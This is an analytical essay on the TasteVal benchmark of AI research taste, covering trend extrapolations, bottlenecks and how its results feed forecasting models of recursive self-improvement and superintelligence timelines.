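Companies could publish more useful measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first is the closest to taste, but it could rise either because models write more of the code or because they make more of the decisions. To separate these causes, a company could randomly divide similar projects between its researchers and a model, giving both the same coding agent and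 computing budget. It could then compare the results once they had been tried at full scale.

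## What follows if the trend is extended into the future?

If the compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, the best model of September 2027 will need about one hour of GPU time to match what the experts achieved with 40 hours. A year later it will need about four minutes, which is less than some experiments take to run. The trend therefore can't continue unchanged for long, but even one more year would matter a great deal for AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into two published models of AI progress, self-reinforcing progress became easier to reach in both, though only under strong assumptions.

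### One and two years ahead

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30x in September 2026. If the trend continues, the multiplier t months later would be 2.30 × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time in months. The table uses the best estimate of d, 3.0 months, and both ends of its 95% interval. The last column shows how much GPU time a model would need to match the experts' 40 hours, assuming a doubling time of 3.0 months.

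| Date | d = 5.0 months | d = 3.0 months | d = 1.7 months | GPU time needed (d = 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 5.3x | 9.2x | 27x | 4.3 hours |
| September 2027 | 12x | 37x | 307x | 65 minutes |
| September 2028 | 64x | 589x | 41,000x | 4 minutes |

The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest after one year and more than 600 times the lowest after two, so the extrapolation gives little information about 2028 except that the figure would be much higher than now.

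An error in the starting level matters less than an error in the growth rate. If Opus 5.5 were really at 1.15x, the lower end of its interval, every date in the table would be three months too early, assuming a three-month doubling time. A model that was only a tenth as efficient in a laboratory as on *TasteVal*, but improved at that rate in both, would reach any given level about ten months later in the laboratory, which is a small delay in a forecast that spans several years. If the growth rate in laboratories is lower, however, the gap widens every month.

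### What could slow the growth

The first limit is the length of an experiment. In the published example task, every submission requires training a model with 33.5 million parameters on 500 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 10¹⁷ in total. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and small models usually use only part of that capacity. At 30%, one training run takes between five and six minutes. A researcher who matched the experts' final score on the first attempt would have a multiplier of about 430x, the maximum possible. If the shortest useful run takes an hour, the limit is 40x, and the three-month line crosses it in about a year.

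The published multiplier could still pass these limits, because Jaffe and Sherburn can add stronger references as models improve. Suppose a future model takes one hour to match a score that Opus 5.5 needed 40 hours to reach and the experts never reached. Its multiplier relative to the experts would be 40 × 2.3, or 92x, but no run would have matched the experts in the 26 minutes which that figure implies. The 92x would be calculated from two separate comparisons, and it would be accurate only if the 2.3x factor between Opus 5.5 and the experts, measured at scores both have reached, also held at the higher score.

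That kind of growth requires scores to keep rising, but scores have limits too. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months. At that rate, it would rise from Opus 5.5's 1.14 to about 2.0 after one year and 3.6 after two. On a task where the naive baseline has a loss of 5.0 and the expert reaches 4.0, a multiplier of 3.6 means a loss of 1.4. A small model trained on a fixed amount of text would almost certainly never reach that loss, no matter who chose the text.

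Noise becomes a bigger obstacle as improvements get smaller. Suppose repeated runs of the same design have a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher runs the old and new designs n times each. The standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). For a true improvement of δ to be twice the standard error, the researcher needs

n = 8σ²/δ²

Detecting an improvement as large as σ takes eight runs of each design, and detecting one half that size takes 32. A model with good judgement can skip some of these tests by reasoning about the answer, but the tests it does run are as noisy as anyone else's.

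Easy improvements may also run out, since none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained an invention. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could produce a "growth spurt" that later fades. If training a model has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, cutting that step's cost by 90% lowers the total cost by 45%. Making the step free lowers the total by only another 5 percentage points, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other step. Some steps also have their own limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

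Taste can also go out of date. A researcher's sense of what will work comes from experience with current methods, and some of that experience becomes less useful when the field adopts new ones. *Research is exploration* treats the speed of this loss as an important unknown in forecasts. If taste goes out of date quickly, models will have to keep relearning it as research speeds up.

### What could speed it up

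Training models directly for experimental taste could make growth faster than the recent trend, at least on tasks with quick automatic scores. Training on past results similarly improved how well small models compare research ideas. Running experiments in parallel could also speed up growth, though Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure this effect.

More thinking also helps. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that making Opus 5.0 think while its experiments ran produced a gain equal to 1.4 months of progress on the trend. But a single gain like this raises the whole line without making it steeper. To make it steeper, developers would have to increase the amount of thinking with every new model, which would raise the cost each time.

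The largest possible effect is a feedback loop, in which models with better taste could help their developers produce the next models sooner, and those models would have better taste still. A straight line on a logarithmic chart leaves out this feedback, so forecasters build models of AI progress in which the pace can change.

### How earlier trends held up

The 14-month doubling time from before December 2025 was a poor guide to 2026. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a multiplier of 0.12x, about three doublings below the experts. At the old rate, models would have matched the experts in mid-2029. But ten months after Opus 4.5's release, Opus 5.5 had more than twice the experts' efficiency.

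METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete, has a longer history and has also needed revision. A lecture in RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives a doubling time of roughly seven months for version 1.1 of the measure. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The two figures probably differ because the longer one includes the slower years before 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 3.3-fold with a doubling time of seven months and 8-fold with one of four months.

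Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what AI must be able to do before it can automate all of a company's coding. He had assumed it would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but after seeing Opus 4.6, he reduced the task length to one year. Together with the faster trend, this change moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The type of task affects the result as much as the period does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's own tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 20 corresponds to 17 months of progress, so two forecasters using the same method could differ by that much just because they chose different tasks. All of the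 tasks in *TasteVal* are easy to check.

In both cases, progress was faster than the older trend. Two cases are not enough to show that the next surprise will also be in that direction, particularly when both measures reflect the same period of rapid progress in the same models.

### Taste compared with general capability

For use in forecasting models, Jaffe and Sherburn replaced release dates with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score of a model's general capability across many benchmarks. This lets a forecasting model calculate the pace of general AI progress, whereas extending a trend over time requires assuming that today's pace will continue.

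The multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8) since GPT-5.2, which scored 153.5. Before that, it doubled every 15.7 points. The test that detected the break over time also detected this break, and fewer than one in 200 artificial series built without a break showed an apparent break as clear.

The speed-up came mostly from larger gains in compute efficiency per point of general capability, and less from faster growth in capability. Before the break, models gained 15.7 points of general capability in 14.0 months, or 1.1 a month. Afterwards they gained 4.6 points in 3.0 months, or 1.5 a month. Capability therefore grew about 1.4 times as fast as before, while each point came with about 3.4 times as many doublings in compute efficiency. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the whole fall in doubling time from 14.0 months to 3.0.

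One explanation is that recent models improved at choosing experiments in particular. Another is that the experts' progress flattens late in a run, so a small gain in score now saves many hours. This flattening may account for roughly half of the speed-up over time, and measuring against the ECI does not remove its effect. A forecaster who uses the 4.6-point figure is therefore assuming that experiments in a laboratory have similarly diminishing returns.

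### The AI Futures Model and the taste-only singularity

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast AI progress with a model in which research taste is central. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides this progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task.

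Better coding matters less over time, because even a company with unlimited programmers has limited computing power for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so the forecasters expect it to drive most of any rapid acceleration.

The fastest scenarios usually involve a "taste-only singularity," in which improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of AI capability come sooner than the last, with no help from better coding or more hardware. Two forces compete. Ideas get harder to find, so suppose that each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as much research effort as the one before. But each doubling also improves the AI's taste, so suppose that the same experiments then produce 2^m times as much research effort. The next doubling takes

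2^(β − m)

times as long as the last. If m is greater than β, the doublings speed up.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If m is 0.7, the next two doublings take about 15 and 18 months, and progress keeps slowing. If m is 1.2, they take 10.4 and 9.1 months, and the times keep shrinking. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than eight years, which is why the word "singularity" is used. Real progress would run into limits first, and the AI Futures Model includes such limits.

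Under Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Replacing 8 with 4.6 makes m about 74% larger, which is the difference between the two cases in the example. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with the 4.6 figure.

| Result | About 8 ECI points per doubling | 4.6 ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 (2030.5) | Late 2028 (2028.9) |
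| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts," and list what has to be true for them to hold:

- The recent growth rate per ECI point continues for as long as the simulations run.
- The parts of taste that *TasteVal* does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly.
- Taste grows at the same rate in large, parallel laboratory experiments as it does on one GPU.
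- Kokotajlo's other settings are right.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend, because nobody has measured how quickly models are improving at choosing problems. The first is also doubtful, because superintelligence is well beyond the range of models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, and the growth rate changed by a factor of more than three even within that range.

Even the evidence for replacing Kokotajlo's original figure of 8 points per doubling is weaker than the results suggest. *TasteVal* gives a reason to prefer a faster rate, but the interval for the new figure runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so it doesn't rule out the original.

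The forecasters also helped design the benchmark, so it measures a quantity their model needs, in units the model can use. But both projects treat taste as a multiplier on experiments. If that idea is wrong, both are wrong, so the fit between them is not independent support for either.

The model's creators are cautious about it. Some of its settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that he trusted its forecast of when coding will be automated more than its forecast of how fast progress will be afterward, and taste matters most in that later period. Lifland moved his median for one milestone from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data.

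METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model for being too sensitive. Changing one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has fewer settings and doesn't separate taste from software engineering, so it has no obvious place for a measurement of taste alone.

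### The economics of recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a narrower question than when superintelligence will arrive.

They describe a loop. Research effort produces better algorithms, which let a company train a more capable model with the same hardware, and the more capable model adds to research effort. Each pass around the loop has to return at least as much as went in. As a formula, the condition is

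r × g × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The figure 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, or one unit on the natural logarithmic scale. The proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point is g, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154.

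The turning point is a 15.4% increase in research effort per ECI point. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 ECI points. At that rate, this increases research effort by 1%, which in turn improves algorithms by another 1%. If the increase per point is smaller, each round adds less than the last and the gains shrink toward zero.

Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. They divided the logarithm of that gain by the 16 points between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. This gives (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09 per point, well short of the required 0.154. They think the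 engineers overestimated their gains, which would make the true average even lower, but also that the effect of each extra point is increasing.

Their model leaves research taste to future work. More capable AI helps only by getting more research labor out of each unit of computing used to run it. The size of this gain per ECI point is γ, which they put between 0.15 and 0.3. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second benefit, which is that better taste gets more out of the computing used for experiments. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, its growth per point is

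ln 2/4.6 = 0.693/4.6 = 0.151

Each benefit counts only in proportion to the money spent on the input it improves. If an input accounts for 40% of research spending and becomes 10% more productive, total research effort rises by about 4%. The condition then becomes

γa + 0.151x > 0.154

where a is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and x is the share that goes to experiments directed by AI. Spending on human researchers doesn't appear on the left, because people's own work does not improve when the AI does.

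Solving for γ shows how much depends on that last point. The table assumes that AI directs every experiment.

| Experiments | AI researchers | Human researchers | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 57% | 33% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 37% | 33% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 0.47 |

With no spending on people, the condition holds across most of the estimated range for γ. Jaffe and Sherburn say 0.21 is high enough for almost any split. Experiments alone contribute 0.151, which is slightly too low, so AI researchers need to add very little.

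When a third of spending goes to people, the other two thirds must meet the whole requirement, so each dollar of it must contribute 0.231 on average instead of 0.154. Experiments contribute far less than that, so every dollar moved from AI researchers to experiments makes the condition harder to meet. Once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, no value of γ in the range is high enough to meet it.

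Actual spending seems to have been on the wrong side of that line. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and another that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If both held at one company, experiments would take about 60% of its spending. Companies may have changed since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But people still set OpenAI's research priorities, so AI does not yet direct all the experiments either.

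The result also assumes that γ doesn't already include some of the benefit of taste. If it does, that part is counted twice. The result depends on the growth rate too, which is uncertain. At 8.8 ECI points per doubling, the slow end of the interval, taste contributes only 0.079 per point, and even a fully automated laboratory that splits its money evenly would need a γ of 0.23.

The threshold of 0.154 is just as uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 0.073. That is below their own estimate of AI's present effect, so acceleration would already be self-sustaining without any contribution from taste. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since companies began using coding agents heavily, which would raise the threshold. There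 is also evidence that many algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. If so, a company with a fixed supply of chips would eventually have better algorithms than it could use.

### Forecasts since the benchmark appeared

The next major revision came a few weeks after *TasteVal*, mainly because METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

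Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, the same ratio that the two *TasteVal* trends imply for general capability. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

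Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, the AI Futures Model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Kokotajlo at the time saw a 50% chance that an AI that makes human researchers obsolete would arrive by the end of 2028. Now all the forecasters expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

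Most of the methods they used gave similar dates. A simple extrapolation of research taste, based on a reduced version of their model, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that researchers report gives mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up moved the median to February 2027. Also requiring that the speed-up had been only 1.2-fold in May made the dates later again.

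Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, and all of them extend a recent burst of progress, so they are not fully independent. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. They also had not worked out why their earlier model failed, so it is unclear how much to trust a corrected version.

AI also has less research taste in the matching simulations than *TasteVal* might suggest. In a typical one, AI in September 2026 has the taste of a median researcher at a leading company. The 2.30x figure compares Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempts on seven well-defined tasks, so the forecasters can accept it and still believe that the model's taste is average in the rest of research.

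Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should be earlier but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks the reaction to METR's report was too strong, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He thinks small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates greatly, so a sensible plan has to work whether such a researcher arrives in 2027 or years later.
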